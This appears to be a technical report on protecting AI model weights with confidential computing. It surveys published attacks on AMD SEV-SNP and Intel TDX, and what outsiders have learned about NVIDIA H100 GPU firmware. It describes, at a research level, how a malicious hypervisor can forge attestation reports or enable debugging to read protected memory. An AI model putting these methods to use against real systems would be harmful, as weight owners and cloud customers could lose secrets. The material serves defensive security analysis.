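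Goodacre's objection is weaker against RAND's proposed cap on outgoing data, because the cap limits total volume whichever processor sends the traffic. But the cap protects only the machines behind it. If the developer keeps its encrypted weights in ordinary cloud storage, a thief can copy the file there and then needs only the key, which is a few dozen bytes long. A forged attestation report could be enough to get the key. The security perimeter therefore has to include the encrypted file and the key service as well as the servers that run the model.

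A published order telling a chip maker to weaken its firmware, or proof that a state had stolen a vendor's signing key, would demonstrate this threat, which is so far only plausible. The lack of such evidence is only mildly reassuring, because states keep these operations secret and the surveillance court's orders are classified.

### A patch cannot undo a theft

A developer cannot recall stolen weights or disable them the way a company can change a stolen password. ANSSI advises cloud providers to install firmware fixes as soon as they are available, to "recover trust" in the manufacturer's part of the system, but a fix protects only weights that nobody has taken. Changing the encryption key does not protect old copies either, because a thief who saved the encrypted file can still open it if they later obtain the old key.

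Even a small risk of theft adds up over the life of a model. If the chance of theft were a constant 1% a month, the chance of at least one theft over three years would be about 30%. The developer might never find out, because an attacker who reads memory through a firmware flaw can do so without leaving any sign in the attestation report.

The theft of model weights is permanent however it happens, including when a cloud administrator steals them from an ordinary server. This is a reason to use every available means of preventing theft, including TEEs. Patches still matter after a first theft because they can keep out other attackers and protect the developer's next model.

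The permanence of a theft also matters less if the stolen model loses its value quickly. A competitor gains little from weights that are worse than a model it can download for free. If stolen models usually reached that point within months, the commercial part of the argument would be weak. The risk of misuse lasts longer, because a model that can help someone build a weapon remains dangerous after better models appear.

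## What attacks on AMD and Intel processors show about the closed code

Between October 2025 and November 2026, researchers at ETH Zurich published five attacks on AMD's SEV-SNP that work through the PSP, the coprocessor that sets up the protection and signs its attestation reports. Each attack let a malicious hypervisor read the memory of a confidential virtual machine (CVM), and four also let it forge the machine's attestation report. In four of the five, the PSP ran AMD's genuine firmware, and the attacker interfered with the PSP's reads and writes on their way to memory. A reviewer who had the firmware's source but no description of the surrounding hardware could easily have missed the problem.

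### How AMD records who owns each page of memory

SEV-SNP encrypts a CVM's memory, but encryption alone does not stop the hypervisor from rearranging it. *RMPocalypse* (Schlüter and Shinde, 2025) gives the example of a virtual machine with one routine that checks a password and another that always returns zero. If zero means the check succeeded, the hypervisor can let anyone log in by swapping the memory pages that hold the two routines, and it does not need to decrypt either page. The previous version of AMD's technology was vulnerable to this kind of attack.

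SEV-SNP prevents it with the Reverse Map Table (RMP), which has a 16-byte entry for every 4-kilobyte page of memory. Each entry records the page's owner and the address at which the page should appear in the owner's memory. The hardware blocks any access that does not match the entry, so the hypervisor can neither write to a CVM's page nor put a different page in its place.

On a server with 4 terabytes of memory, the table takes up 16 gigabytes. That is far too much to fit on the processor, so AMD keeps the table in ordinary memory. The table's entries for its own pages protect it by reserving those pages for AMD's firmware.

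An empty table cannot block writes to itself, so when the hypervisor asks for SEV-SNP to start, the PSP has to block everyone else's writes by some other means until it has filled in the table. If an attacker alters the right entry during this time, the page that holds the entry becomes writable. The attacker can then change the entries for neighbouring pages and continue through the whole table. According to the attack's website, *RMPocalypse*, overwriting 8 bytes is enough to start this.

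Control of the RMP matters because this table also protects a page of records that the PSP keeps in main memory for each CVM. The records include the measurement of the image the CVM started from and a bit that determines whether the hypervisor may use AMD's debugging commands. The PSP encrypts this page but does not check whether anyone has altered it, because the RMP should prevent any changes.

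An attacker who gets past the RMP can scramble the part of the page that contains the debugging bit. Each try has a 50% chance of switching debugging on. Once debugging is on, the PSP will decrypt the machine's memory at the hypervisor's request. The attacker can also copy the encrypted measurement of an approved image into the records of an altered one. The PSP then signs an attestation report for the approved image even though the altered one is running.

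A forged report is more useful than the debugging bit to someone stealing model weights. With a forged report, the attacker can get the key from the developer's key service and decrypt a stored copy of the weights. In the RMPocalypse tests, one attempt to set the debugging bit and decrypt a page took up to 0.9 milliseconds. At that speed, reading a terabyte of weights one page at a time would take about two and a half days.

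### A missing barrier: RMPocalypse

RMPocalypse requires only control of the hypervisor. According to the source code AMD has published for part of the PSP's firmware, two barriers should protect the RMP while the PSP fills it in, one in the processor's main cores and one at the memory controller. Schlüter and Shinde found that the barrier in the cores was not working. A core could therefore change the table and hold the change in its cache, the small, fast memory next to the core. The barrier at the memory controller kept the change out of main memory only until the PSP finished and removed that barrier. The change then overwrote what the PSP had written.

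Schlüter and Shinde confirmed the flaw on AMD's Zen 3, Zen 4 and Zen 5 server processors. On Zen 5, they could switch on debugging with 99.9% probability in at most 7.2 milliseconds.

Closed code made the cause of this flaw hard to establish. The published source contains a request to raise the barrier in the cores, but the request goes to the PSP's operating system, whose source AMD has not released. Schlüter and Shinde at first suspected, from comments in the published code, that the PSP and the cores were reading different versions of memory. Their experiments suggested that the missing barrier was the cause instead, but they could not find out why it was missing. The published code was also almost two years old, and AMD had updated the firmware 19 times since.

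AMD reproduced the attack and attributed it to a race condition, an error in the relative timing of two processes, according to a notice in MiTAC Computing's *Security Center*. Someone with the source code of the PSP's operating system might have noticed that the barrier did not work. But that code would not have been enough if the fault lay in how the cores responded to the request.

### Writes that never reached the table: Fabricked and Mior

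The Fabricked attack interfered with the routes between the PSP and memory. The parts of an AMD server processor communicate over an interconnect called the Infinity Fabric, which uses routing rules to send each request to main memory or to a device, such as a graphics card. The PSP sets the rules for main memory. The UEFI later sets the rules for devices and should then signal the PSP to lock them.

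Schlüter and colleagues modified the UEFI on a test server so that it never sent the request to lock the rules. SEV-SNP still started, because the PSP's firmware did not check that the rules were locked.

This was harmful mainly because, as experiments showed, the interconnect applied the device rules first to everything the PSP sent, including writes to main memory. The hypervisor could therefore assign the RMP's addresses to a device during initialisation. The interconnect then discarded the PSP's writes to the RMP, initialisation finished without an error, and the table kept the contents that the hypervisor had prepared.

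The attack then switched on debugging in a victim's CVM. Over 1,006 runs, this took an average of 1.59 milliseconds and 1.97 tries, consistent with a 50% chance of success on each try. Forging an attestation report worked every time.

Schlüter and colleagues classify the missing check as a firmware vulnerability. Without access to AMD's internal designs, they could not determine whether the routing was a hardware bug, a deliberate design or the result of a signal lost between two components. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* lists updates to the platform's start-up firmware for all three processor generations but no microcode changes. AMD evidently considered a firmware fix sufficient, whatever the cause of the routing.

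The initialisation was still unsafe after that fix. In November 2026, an ETH Zurich team that included some of the same researchers published Mior, an attack that also redirects the PSP's writes, but to the memory of a graphics card that the attacker controls. According to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026), the team chose a graphics card because it believes the PSP reads the values back to check them. The card could return the values the PSP had written, so the check passed while part of the real table stayed uninitialised.

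In all 1,000 attempts, the team switched on debugging, then read and changed a CVM's memory. In a separate test, it made a malicious virtual machine produce attestation reports for a harmless image. Both tests worked even with ciphertext hiding, an optional feature that stops the hypervisor from reading a CVM's encrypted memory. The team says Mior is a separate flaw from Fabricked and also worked on firmware from before the Fabricked fix. The team ran the attack on a single Zen 5 processor and considers Zen 3 and Zen 4 potentially affected.

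Both attacks require control of the UEFI and the hypervisor, and Mior also requires control of a device such as the graphics card. Some motherboards start only with firmware signed by their maker, which would hinder an outside intruder who had taken over the hypervisor, but not a dishonest cloud provider that designs its own motherboards and signs their firmware. SEV-SNP should protect against both the intruder and the provider, since AMD explicitly treats the UEFI as untrusted. Fabricked did not test its attack on rented cloud machines, because providers restrict changes to their firmware and a mistake could have ruined the machine.

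### Misusing the PSP's privileges and its view of memory: BreakFAST and Staleus

BreakFAST and Staleus need no change to the UEFI and do not depend on when SEV-SNP starts. In BreakFAST, the attacker uses the PSP's authority. Requests on AMD's interconnect carry one of eight privilege levels. The PSP's requests have the highest level and the hypervisor's have the lowest, so the hypervisor cannot change the settings of the chip's more sensitive components.

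Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde found in *BREAKFAST* that the hypervisor could nevertheless choose the addresses at which some of these components respond. They made a component's addresses overlap with those of ordinary memory, then used a CVM of their own, with debugging allowed, to have the PSP copy data there. The PSP's checks passed because its map of the system still showed ordinary memory at that address, but the interconnect delivered the data to the component with the PSP's privilege level attached. This is called a confused deputy attack, in which a program that lacks a permission gets a more privileged program to act for it.

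One of the components, which AMD's public documents name but do not explain, gave access to the settings of the whole chip. Giersfeld and colleagues used it to switch off the RMP checks on devices, which let an ordinary graphics card rewrite a victim's records. They switched on debugging in all 100,000 trials, taking 3.2 milliseconds on average. The attack requires a device that can access memory directly, but AI servers have many of these, so the requirement would not stop an attacker.

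Giersfeld and colleagues identify three causes. The PSP uses its highest privilege for routine work that does not need it, the hypervisor can move the components' addresses, and the interconnect ignores the PSP's indication that a request is meant for main memory. Only the first is clearly visible in the PSP's source code. AMD (2026) describes one of the underlying flaws as a missing lock on certain registers and warns that it could let an attacker run code on the PSP itself, which is more than the researchers demonstrated.

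Staleus exploits differences between the data in main memory and in the processor's caches. A core that changes data may keep the new version in its cache for a while, leaving an outdated copy in main memory. Normally the interconnect checks the caches whenever the PSP reads or writes. *STALEUS* (Schlüter and Shinde, 2026) shows that the hypervisor could turn off these checks for the PSP by changing one setting.

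With the checks off, the PSP could read outdated data, and old data from a cache could later overwrite what the PSP had written. The researchers saved the encrypted records of a CVM with debugging switched on. They then used the mismatch to put these records where the PSP had just created a fresh page, and the PSP accepted them as valid records for the victim's machine. The attack worked every time and required only control of the hypervisor. In another test, the researchers discarded a CVM's writes to memory, so a program asking for fresh random numbers got whatever had been on the page before. Cryptographic keys made from such numbers may be predictable.

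AMD's published code did not describe the setting behind Staleus. Schlüter and Shinde found a related name in openSIL, AMD's open start-up code, then searched other public software for it. They found it in Linux driver files for a generation of AMD graphics processors from 2017, which use the same interconnect as the server processors. They guessed that the server processors had a similar setting and located it by experiment.

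*Overview of Interconnect Corruption Attacks (XCA)*, a summary by the ETH Zurich researchers, traces this family of attacks to a change in whom AMD trusts. AMD designed the interconnect for servers on which the UEFI and the hypervisor are trusted to configure it. Under SEV-SNP, both are considered potential attackers, but they can still change some of the settings. The researchers argue that the interconnect has too many interacting settings to test exhaustively or verify formally. That may be too pessimistic, since AMD could lock every setting that SEV-SNP relies on before any untrusted code runs. But AMD would first need a complete list of those settings, and Mior suggests that it did not have one when it fixed Fabricked.

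### Mistakes in the closed code itself

Some flaws do lie entirely inside closed code, and one of the most serious was in how AMD's processors check microcode updates. AMD signs each update, and the processor should reject any without a valid signature. In *Zen and the Art of Microcode Hacking* (2025), Google's security engineers reported that the check computed its fingerprints with AES-CMAC, which is safe for this purpose only if its key stays secret, but AMD had used an example key from a public US standard.

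Anyone who recognised the key could create a new signing key with the same fingerprint as AMD's and use it to sign their own microcode. Loading that microcode required administrator rights on the host. The engineers demonstrated this by making the processor's random-number instruction always return 4. This flaw, CVE-2024-56161, undermines SEV-SNP because microcode is part of its trusted computing base. A cryptographer who read the source of the check would very probably have spotted the flaw, unlike those used in the ETH Zurich attacks.

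The PSP's firmware has also contained ordinary programming errors. stack.watch's *AMD SEV Firmware Improper Init Corrupts RMP Memory* (2026) describes a variable that the firmware used before giving it a value, which could let an administrator corrupt memory that the RMP protects. According to stack.watch, another flaw disclosed the same day let a malicious hypervisor bypass the RMP because the firmware mishandled overlapping memory ranges. An earlier review of the PSP, *AMD Secure Processor for Confidential Computing* (Cohen, Forshaw and colleagues, 2022), reported that a routine for verifying signatures could write outside its intended area of memory.

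Automated tools can find many errors of this kind once they have the source. But coding errors can't be sharply separated from the interconnect problem. stack.watch also lists missing checks in the code that initialises the RMP, which could cause the firmware to misidentify device memory. An auditor would need to know how the hardware treats device memory to see why those checks were necessary.

### Leaks from the processor cores

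Skyfall, which researchers at ETH Zurich and Google published in the same week as Mior, lets a hypervisor read part of a CVM's saved state without involving the PSP's firmware. The hypervisor deliberately makes the CVM fail to start. By then the processor has loaded that part of the state into its cache, and it leaves the data there without the usual clean-up. The hypervisor can then recover the data through a group of AMD flaws known as Transient Scheduler Attacks, in which the timing of instructions reveals information.

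The Hacker News reports that the team recovered the contents of a CVM's registers, the small stores inside a core that hold the values the core is working on. The team also recovered a disk-encryption key, but for this test it had altered the CVM's operating system to pause while the key was in the registers. A real attacker would have to stop the machine at the right moment from outside, and the team points to an existing technique for doing so. Stealing a whole model through registers would be slow, but a decryption key is small enough to steal this way.

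AMD's fix for Skyfall includes a microcode update, so fixing a flaw in a core does not always require a new chip. The source code of the old microcode might have shown that the microcode did not clear leftover data, but it would not have shown that instruction timing could reveal that data, because that depends on the circuits.

In *StackWarp*, Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues attacked another part of the core, the stack engine, which tracks where a program stores its temporary data. A hypervisor can change the core's configuration to corrupt this information in a CVM that shares the core. AMD's *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability* rates the flaw 3.2 out of 10 on one version of the standard severity scale and 4.6 on a newer one. These scores look low for an attack that, according to Giersfeld and colleagues, can extract secrets and gain higher privileges inside the CVM.

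SEV-SNP's memory encryption turns the same data at the same address into the same ciphertext, so a hypervisor that can see the ciphertext may recognise repeated values. *Heracles* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2025) showed that a hypervisor can learn about the contents of encrypted pages by moving them. AMD had documented both the encryption method and the command for moving pages, so finding this weakness did not depend on secret code.

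### Published attacks on Intel TDX

Researchers have published fewer software attacks on Intel TDX, and the best-known ones do not involve Intel's closed code. In 2024, ETH Zurich researchers attacked both TDX and SEV-SNP with Heckler, which sends a CVM malicious interrupts (signals that make a processor stop its current work and deal with an event). SecurityWeek reported that the attack bypassed authentication and gave the researchers full administrator rights inside the CVM. AMD said the vulnerability was in the open-source Linux code that supports SEV-SNP.

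*TDXdown* (2024), by Wilke, Sieck and Eisenbarth, targeted a defence in the TDX module. The defence is meant to detect a hypervisor that interrupts a CVM after every instruction, which reveals a lot about what the CVM is doing. It relied on the time between interruptions. The researchers slowed the processor down so that this time looked normal even when only one instruction had run.

Google's reviewers found the CVM takeover flaw in the same module, whose source code is public. As with AMD, many of the known flaws are in or near the parts that outsiders can examine.

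No attack like Fabricked is publicly known on Intel processors, where MCHECK and the signed loaders check the platform's configuration. The Fabricked paper reports that this check is too poorly documented to analyse. It notes that Google reviewers had earlier considered the threat of a malicious UEFI and found no weakness, but had also complained about missing specifications and source code.

The BreakFAST team met the same obstacle with Intel's Management Engine. The engine can access many of the chip's internal connections, and the team could not determine whether untrusted software could redirect its requests. The team does cite earlier work that found an undocumented instruction in several Intel processors, which gives high-privilege access to some of these connections. None of this amounts to an attack on TDX, which is designed to protect a CVM's memory from the engine.

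### Which flaws published source could have exposed

The table sorts the attacks by where the flaw is. The last column gives a judgement of what a competent reviewer with the source code but no internal hardware documents could have found before the attack became known.

| Attack or flaw | Location of the flaw | Access needed | Would published source have exposed it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMPocalypse | Missing barrier in the cores, which the PSP's operating system should have raised | Hypervisor | Perhaps, if it included the PSP's operating system |
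| Fabricked | Missing check in PSP firmware; routing in the interconnect | Hypervisor and UEFI | The missing check, but not the routing |
| Mior | Routing of the PSP's writes during initialisation | Hypervisor, UEFI and a device | Unlikely without hardware documentation |
| BreakFAST | Unlocked settings and routing in the interconnect; excessive PSP privilege | Hypervisor and a device | The excessive privilege, but not the routing |
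| Staleus | Unlocked setting in the interconnect | Hypervisor | Unlikely without hardware documentation |
| AMD microcode signature flaw | Signature check in the processor | Administrator rights on the host | Very likely |
| PSP programming errors | PSP firmware | Hypervisor or administrator rights | Very likely |
| Skyfall | Data left in the processor's cache | Hypervisor | Unlikely |
| StackWarp | Configuration of the processor core | Hypervisor | Unlikely |
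| Heracles | Memory encryption and the movement of pages | Hypervisor | Already visible in the documented design |
| Heckler (AMD and Intel) | Handling of interrupts inside the CVM | Hypervisor | Source was already public |
| TDXdown (Intel) | TDX module | Hypervisor | Yes; Intel publishes this source |

Source code would have helped most with the microcode signature and the PSP's programming errors. For the attacks on the interconnect, outsiders mainly lacked a description of the hardware. Without one, an auditor with the complete PSP source would have seen firmware that wrote the right values to the right addresses. A customer who wants assurance about SEV-SNP therefore needs AMD to publish a description of the hardware as well as the firmware source.

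AMD's partial openness still contributed to most of these discoveries. The researchers used the published PSP source to find out what the RMP's initialisation should do, and openSIL to identify settings that the hypervisor could change. For BreakFAST, the PSP source also showed which registers control the RMP checks on devices. An attacker could have used the same material to find the flaws, and AMD would not then have known to fix them. Schlüter and Shinde thanked AMD for publishing the code and urged it to continue.

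### What AMD's longer list says about relative safety

A count of published attacks is a poor measure of whether AMD or Intel is safer. All five attacks through the PSP come from ETH Zurich, and several researchers worked on more than one of them. Fabricked targets AMD because the researchers could not analyse Intel's system. If Intel had published more and AMD less, the same people might have found many attacks on TDX.

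The list contains some evidence against AMD that does not depend on how many people were looking for flaws. Three separate attacks have defeated the initialisation of the RMP. Any design could contain one mistake, but three in the same procedure suggest that the procedure itself is fragile. The procedure relies on a coprocessor that reaches memory through connections that untrusted software can partly configure. The consequences were worse because the encrypted records had no integrity check, so getting past the RMP was enough to switch on debugging.

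TDX, by contrast, runs its checks on the main processor. *Staleus* (2026), the website for that attack, states that Staleus does not apply to TDX because TDX has no coprocessor like the PSP as its root of trust. This is an advantage against attacks that deceive a coprocessor, but it does not protect against a mistake in MCHECK or the TDX module, such as the takeover flaw that Google found. DDRop, an attack that The Hacker News reported in September 2026, breaks both TDX and SEV-SNP.

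A developer therefore has some reason to worry more about AMD's interconnect than about the rest of SEV-SNP, but very little evidence on whether Intel's interconnect is better. A developer who chooses TDX because it has a shorter list of attacks is relying partly on a difference in design and partly on a check that independent researchers have not been able to examine.

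## What outsiders have established about NVIDIA's GPU firmware

NVIDIA's H100 does not encrypt its memory, so a model's weights sit there unencrypted while the model runs. AMD and Intel processors, by contrast, encrypt the main memory of a confidential virtual machine (CVM). *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the H100 relies solely on access control to keep the server's operator out. A mistake in the firmware that sets up this access control could therefore expose the weights directly.

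These researchers work at IBM Research and Ohio State University. A fuller version of their study, *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* by Gu, Valdez and colleagues, appeared at the MLSys conference in 2026. They did not inspect the firmware, because NVIDIA withholds its source code. NVIDIA also lists encrypted firmware among the security features it added to earlier GPU generations, so outsiders may not even have a readable binary for some of it.

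The researchers worked instead from the parts they could see, an approach that Gu and colleagues call "infer the unknown from the known". NVIDIA publishes the source of its kernel-mode driver, which runs in the CVM's operating system and controls the GPU. The researchers modified this driver to log everything it sent to the GPU and received back. They also replaced an encryption library to observe the calls that NVIDIA's closed software made to it. They then compared the results with NVIDIA's patents, which are more detailed than its white papers but also cover designs that NVIDIA may not have built.

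Their test server had two AMD processors with SEV-SNP and eight H100s. Confidential mode on that server did not support several GPUs at once, so each CVM had a single H100. The researchers tested two CVMs, one with version 550 of NVIDIA's driver and one with version 570.

### The engines that protect GPU memory

NVIDIA splits confidential computing among several engines inside the GPU. Three are small processors that run their own firmware, and a fourth kind, the copy engine, moves data.

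| Engine | Job | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation Security Processor (FSP) | Starts early and checks the first firmware that the GSP will run | Driver code and NVIDIA's statements |
| GPU System Processor (GSP) | Manages the GPU and agrees on encryption keys with the driver | Recorded traffic between the driver and the GSP |
| Secure Processor (SEC2) | Sets up protected memory, produces attestation reports, checks signed commands and erases memory | Patents, except for the signed commands, which the researchers recorded |
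| Copy engines | Move data in and out of protected memory, decrypting or encrypting it on the way | Driver code and patents |

NVIDIA has given conflicting accounts of which processor, SEC2 or the FSP, switches on confidential mode and handles attestation. In a 2023 talk, its engineers said the FSP did both, but its patents assign both jobs to SEC2. Gu and colleagues say the difference does not matter for security because customers must trust both processors anyway. That is true for a customer deciding whether to trust the chip, but an auditor would need to know which processor's code to read.

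The weights belong in an area called the compute protected region, which can take up about 90% of the GPU's memory. Neither the host nor another GPU should be able to read it directly. A copy engine encrypts data that it moves out of the region, and it decrypts incoming data and checks it for tampering. Once a computing core has used the region, the hardware should block that core from accessing any memory outside the region. This stops a program from copying the weights into the unprotected part of GPU memory.

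These rules would protect the weights well if the GPU always followed them. But the evidence that it does comes mainly from NVIDIA's documents, because the researchers could not observe what the engines do inside the chip.

### From power-on to encryption keys

An NVIDIA engineer described the boot order on the company's developer forum. Some boards have an external security chip, which starts first, followed by the FSP, the GSP and SEC2. On those boards, both the external chip and the FSP's read-only boot code check the FSP's firmware. Gu and colleagues then reconstructed how the GSP starts:

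1. The driver takes two firmware images from its own installation files, a small loader and the GSP's main firmware, and places them in unprotected memory.
2. It sends the FSP the loader's address, along with hashes, public keys and signatures.
3. The FSP copies the loader, verifies NVIDIA's signature and lets it run.
4. The loader reserves space in GPU memory, copies the main firmware there and verifies it too.
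5. The loader starts the main firmware.

The host can change the images while they are in unprotected memory, but the GPU checks its own copies and should reject altered ones. The researchers could follow the first two steps in the driver's source code. The signature checks happen inside the GPU, and the study does not report testing whether the GPU rejects a deliberately altered image. The GSP then starts SEC2, but this step is also hidden inside the chip.

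The driver and the GSP agree on a shared secret using SPDM, a standard protocol for authenticating devices, and derive 44 session keys from it. Six keys protect traffic with the GSP, six protect traffic with SEC2, and 32 belong to the copy engines. Each of the H100's eight logical copy engines has four keys, with separate keys for incoming and outgoing data and for the operating system and ordinary programs.

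*NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2023), a white paper that NVIDIA updated in August 2025, describes the encryption as AES-GCM, a standard method that also adds a tag to each message so that the receiver can detect changes. Both ends keep a counter that advances with every message. If the host records a message and resends it later, the receiver's counter has already advanced and the check fails.

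The driver keeps its copies of these keys inside the CVM, so Gu and colleagues warn that an attacker who breaks into the CVM also defeats the GPU's protection. The attacks on AMD's SEV-SNP let a hypervisor read a CVM's memory, where an attacker could look for the GPU keys without needing a flaw in NVIDIA's firmware.

### What a GPU attestation report contains

NVIDIA fuses a unique secret, the device identity key, into each GPU at the factory. The GPU combines this secret with measurements of its firmware to derive a second key, which signs its attestation reports. Changing the firmware should therefore change the signing key.

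A chain of five certificates connects the signing key to NVIDIA. The GPU supplies the first two, for the signing key and the device's identity. The driver supplies the other three, for the factory's provisioning authority, the GPU model and NVIDIA's root authority. Gu and colleagues found that the verifier, the program that checks the report, discards the driver's root certificate and uses its own copy. This prevents a compromised driver from making a fake GPU look genuine by supplying a false root certificate. The verifier also checks with NVIDIA whether it has revoked any of the certificates.

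The report contains 64 measurement records, each with a hash of a component such as a piece of firmware or a configuration setting. It also lists the versions of the driver and the VBIOS, the GPU's start-up firmware. The verifier uses these versions to download lists of approved hashes from NVIDIA, checks NVIDIA's signature on the lists and compares each record with them. If all the records match, the user can mark the GPU as ready for confidential work.

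A match is good evidence that the GPU is running firmware NVIDIA released. But a developer cannot trace the hashes back to published source code, as they can with Intel's TDX module.

A mismatch can occur without tampering. NVIDIA repairs some Hopper GPUs by permanently switching off faulty memory channels, which changes the chip's measurements. With some versions of the 550 driver, a repaired GPU could fail attestation. NVIDIA says such failures are not a security vulnerability, which is plausible, but customers have to rely on its explanation of which changes are harmless.

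### What the host can still read from the GPU

Normally, a server's administrators can read and change the GPU's control registers, which hold its settings and status, through a 16-megabyte range of addresses. Confidential mode is supposed to block most of this access. To test this, Gu and colleagues wrote a program that read the whole range four bytes at a time, about 4.2 million reads. They ran it once in ordinary mode and once in confidential mode.

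In ordinary mode, 7.94% of the reads returned a non-zero value, 80.25% returned an error, and the rest returned zero. In confidential mode, 99.78% returned zero and 0.19% returned an error, while 1,042 fields, about 0.02%, still returned a non-zero value.

The number of non-zero control-register fields fell from about 333,000 in ordinary mode to 1,042 in confidential mode, a drop of 99.7%. This is one of the study's most direct measurements. The researchers also claimed in their conference slides that confidential mode "hides 99.78% control registers", but this overstates the result because most of the addresses gave no useful value in ordinary mode either.

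The purpose of most of the remaining fields is unknown. NVIDIA does not publish a description of its control registers, and its open software mentions only a few of them. Some of the fields are probably harmless, since an operator still needs to manage the GPU. For example, Gu and colleagues found that the GPU reports new memory errors to the driver through a register that the host can also read. They want NVIDIA to explain what the exposed fields do and why they must stay visible.

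The scan read the registers but did not write to them. A register that returns zero might still accept a new value, so the scan cannot rule out that the host could make harmful changes to the GPU's settings. The scan also did not cover the protected memory that holds the weights. The study describes how host access to that memory is blocked but does not report a similar attempt to get past the block.

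### Six ways for data to reach the GPU

A CVM and its GPU exchange data over PCIe, the connection between a computer's processor and its devices. The host can observe or alter this traffic. On earlier systems that did not encrypt the traffic, researchers reconstructed AI models from it. To protect the data, the CVM and the GPU encrypt or sign it before placing it in a shared staging buffer.

Gu and colleagues identified six paths data can take through such buffers. They looked for information the host could still see and anything it might be able to change.

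| Path | Purpose | Main finding |
|---|---|---|
| Commands to the GSP | Control the GPU | Contents encrypted, but queue information exposed |
| Memory transfers through the GSP | Move small amounts of data | Encrypted, but timing can reveal the size |
| Memory fault reports | Tell the driver about errors | Encrypted, with a minor leak about when errors occur |
| Unified virtual memory | Moves data automatically between processor and GPU memory | Most data protected, but SEC2's queue exposed |
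| Memory erasure | Clears old data | Commands signed but readable; completion signals unprotected |
| CUDA | Runs programs and transfers their data, including weights | Unknown because the code is closed |

For the first path, the researchers logged the commands between the driver and the GSP and identified them using NVIDIA's codes for 1,588 command types. They then copied the shared memory from the hypervisor, as a malicious operator could. The commands' contents were encrypted, but their headers and the pointers to the next command were not. One header field, which gives the number of parts in a command, was often enough to guess the command's type.

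This information is also easy to find. A table in the shared memory lists the addresses of all the queues, and its first entry is its own address, so an attacker can search memory for a page that begins with its own address. By changing the pointers, the attacker might then make the GPU skip, repeat or reorder commands. The researchers demonstrated the leak but described this manipulation only as a possibility. They recommend encrypting the queue information as well.

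The second path leaks less. The researchers timed 4,394 transfers (453 reads and 3,941 writes) over the life of one CVM. Transfers of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer than those of 8 to 256 bytes, so a host that watches the timing could tell large transfers from small ones. This might reveal something about the GPU's activity but would not reveal the data.

The weakness in the unified memory path comes from its startup, when SEC2 sets up 16 pairs of secure channels through which the driver then sends its encrypted work. SEC2's own command queue stays in unprotected shared memory, so an attacker could try to point it at malicious commands. However, the driver signs the genuine commands, and SEC2 should reject any without a valid signature.

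A similar problem affects memory erasure. When the driver frees GPU memory, SEC2 should overwrite it so that nobody can recover the old contents. The driver signs these commands, but SEC2 cannot encrypt or sign its reply. A malicious host could therefore falsely report to the driver that an erasure had finished. The researchers did not report carrying out this attack or recovering any data. According to NVIDIA's patents, SEC2 also wipes memory during a reset, before the host can see it, which would limit the damage.

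### What this means for the weights

CUDA, NVIDIA's platform for running programs on its GPUs, copies model weights from the confidential virtual machine (CVM) into GPU memory. This path matters most for the weights, and the researchers marked its security as unknown. Most of the copying happens in closed software that makes little use of the open driver.

Gu and colleagues found indirect evidence that CUDA encrypts the weights. They wrote a test program that copied data to the GPU and ran a calculation, and they intercepted its calls to the encryption library OpenSSL. CUDA's closed driver obtained keys for SEC2 and for the copy engines. The researchers infer that the driver encrypts large data, such as weights, with the copy-engine keys and that the GPU then decrypts it in the protected region, but they label this account as speculation.

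In their slides, the researchers conclude more confidently that GPU confidential computing "secures bulk data". This is probably right, since the closed driver fetches the necessary keys and NVIDIA designed the copy engines for this purpose. A direct test would be more convincing, but the study does not report one. A researcher could load a file with a recognisable pattern and search the shared memory for that pattern from the hypervisor, without NVIDIA's source code.

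None of the confirmed leaks exposed weights. An operator could learn when the GPU was busy, roughly which commands it received and how large some transfers were. This might help someone guess how a model works, but it is far less valuable than a copy of the model.

There is much less evidence about how well the weights are protected once they are inside the GPU. The researchers could not check whether SEC2 sets up the protected region correctly, whether a copy engine always encrypts data leaving that region, or whether the firmware has a hidden way to read the region. A flaw in any of these protections could expose the weights even if traffic outside the GPU looked normal.

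### NVIDIA's response and published flaws

The researchers reported all their findings to NVIDIA's product security team. Their 2026 paper does not mention a reply. NVIDIA publishes a list of people it thanks for reporting flaws, but none of the eight researchers appears in the entries for 2025 and 2026. NVIDIA may have decided that the findings were not vulnerabilities, or it may have made changes without crediting anyone.

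NVIDIA did give erasure commands two keys of their own in newer drivers. Older drivers signed these commands with the same key as commands for unified memory. One of the new keys could encrypt the erasure commands, but Gu and colleagues found that the driver did not yet use it. They do not say whether NVIDIA added the keys because of their report.

NVIDIA has also disclosed flaws in its data-centre firmware. In September 2025, it reported that a wrong setting in the VBIOS could let an attacker choose an unsafe level of debugging access. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-23301* (2025), a record from Spain's cybersecurity institute, rates the flaw's severity at 4.2 out of 10 and lists denial of service as the possible result. RedGem's *CVE-2025-23301* (2025), a copy of NVIDIA's record, lists both Hopper and Blackwell systems as affected. NIST's *CVE-2025-23302 Detail* describes the same problem in another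 component, LS10.

NVIDIA rated the VBIOS flaw on the assumption that it does not let an attacker read confidential data. That may be correct, but the published records do not specify what the unsafe debugging level unlocks. Debugging access is a concern for confidential computing because it can let an outsider see the chip's internal state. Nertney and Mandakolathur say that confidential mode disables JTAG, a common hardware debugging connection, but the records do not show whether the flaw affected GPUs in that mode.

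Other flaws were in firmware near the GPU. NVIDIA's *Security Bulletin* (2025) announced a fix for one that gave a server's management controller unauthorised access to another controller on the GPU board. In March 2026, NVIDIA disclosed that an attacker could change registers through a microcontroller in its B300 systems. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-33242* (2026) rates this flaw 5.9 and lists data tampering as a possible result. NIST records that NVIDIA classified the underlying weakness as a lock that internal or debugging modes can override.

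The firmware of DGX Spark, NVIDIA's desktop AI computer, has had more serious flaws. In November 2025, the UAE Cyber Security Council warned that one critical flaw could let a privileged user reach protected areas of the chip. NVIDIA credits its own offensive security team with finding this flaw and 13 others in the same product. Another firmware flaw followed in August 2026, and INCIBE's *CVE-2026-47626* (2026) rates its severity at 8.2.

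DGX Spark uses a different chip, so these flaws provide little direct evidence about the H100. But they show that NVIDIA's security firmware can contain serious mistakes and that a team inside the company can find many of them. That team presumably has access to the source code, unlike the researchers who studied the H100.

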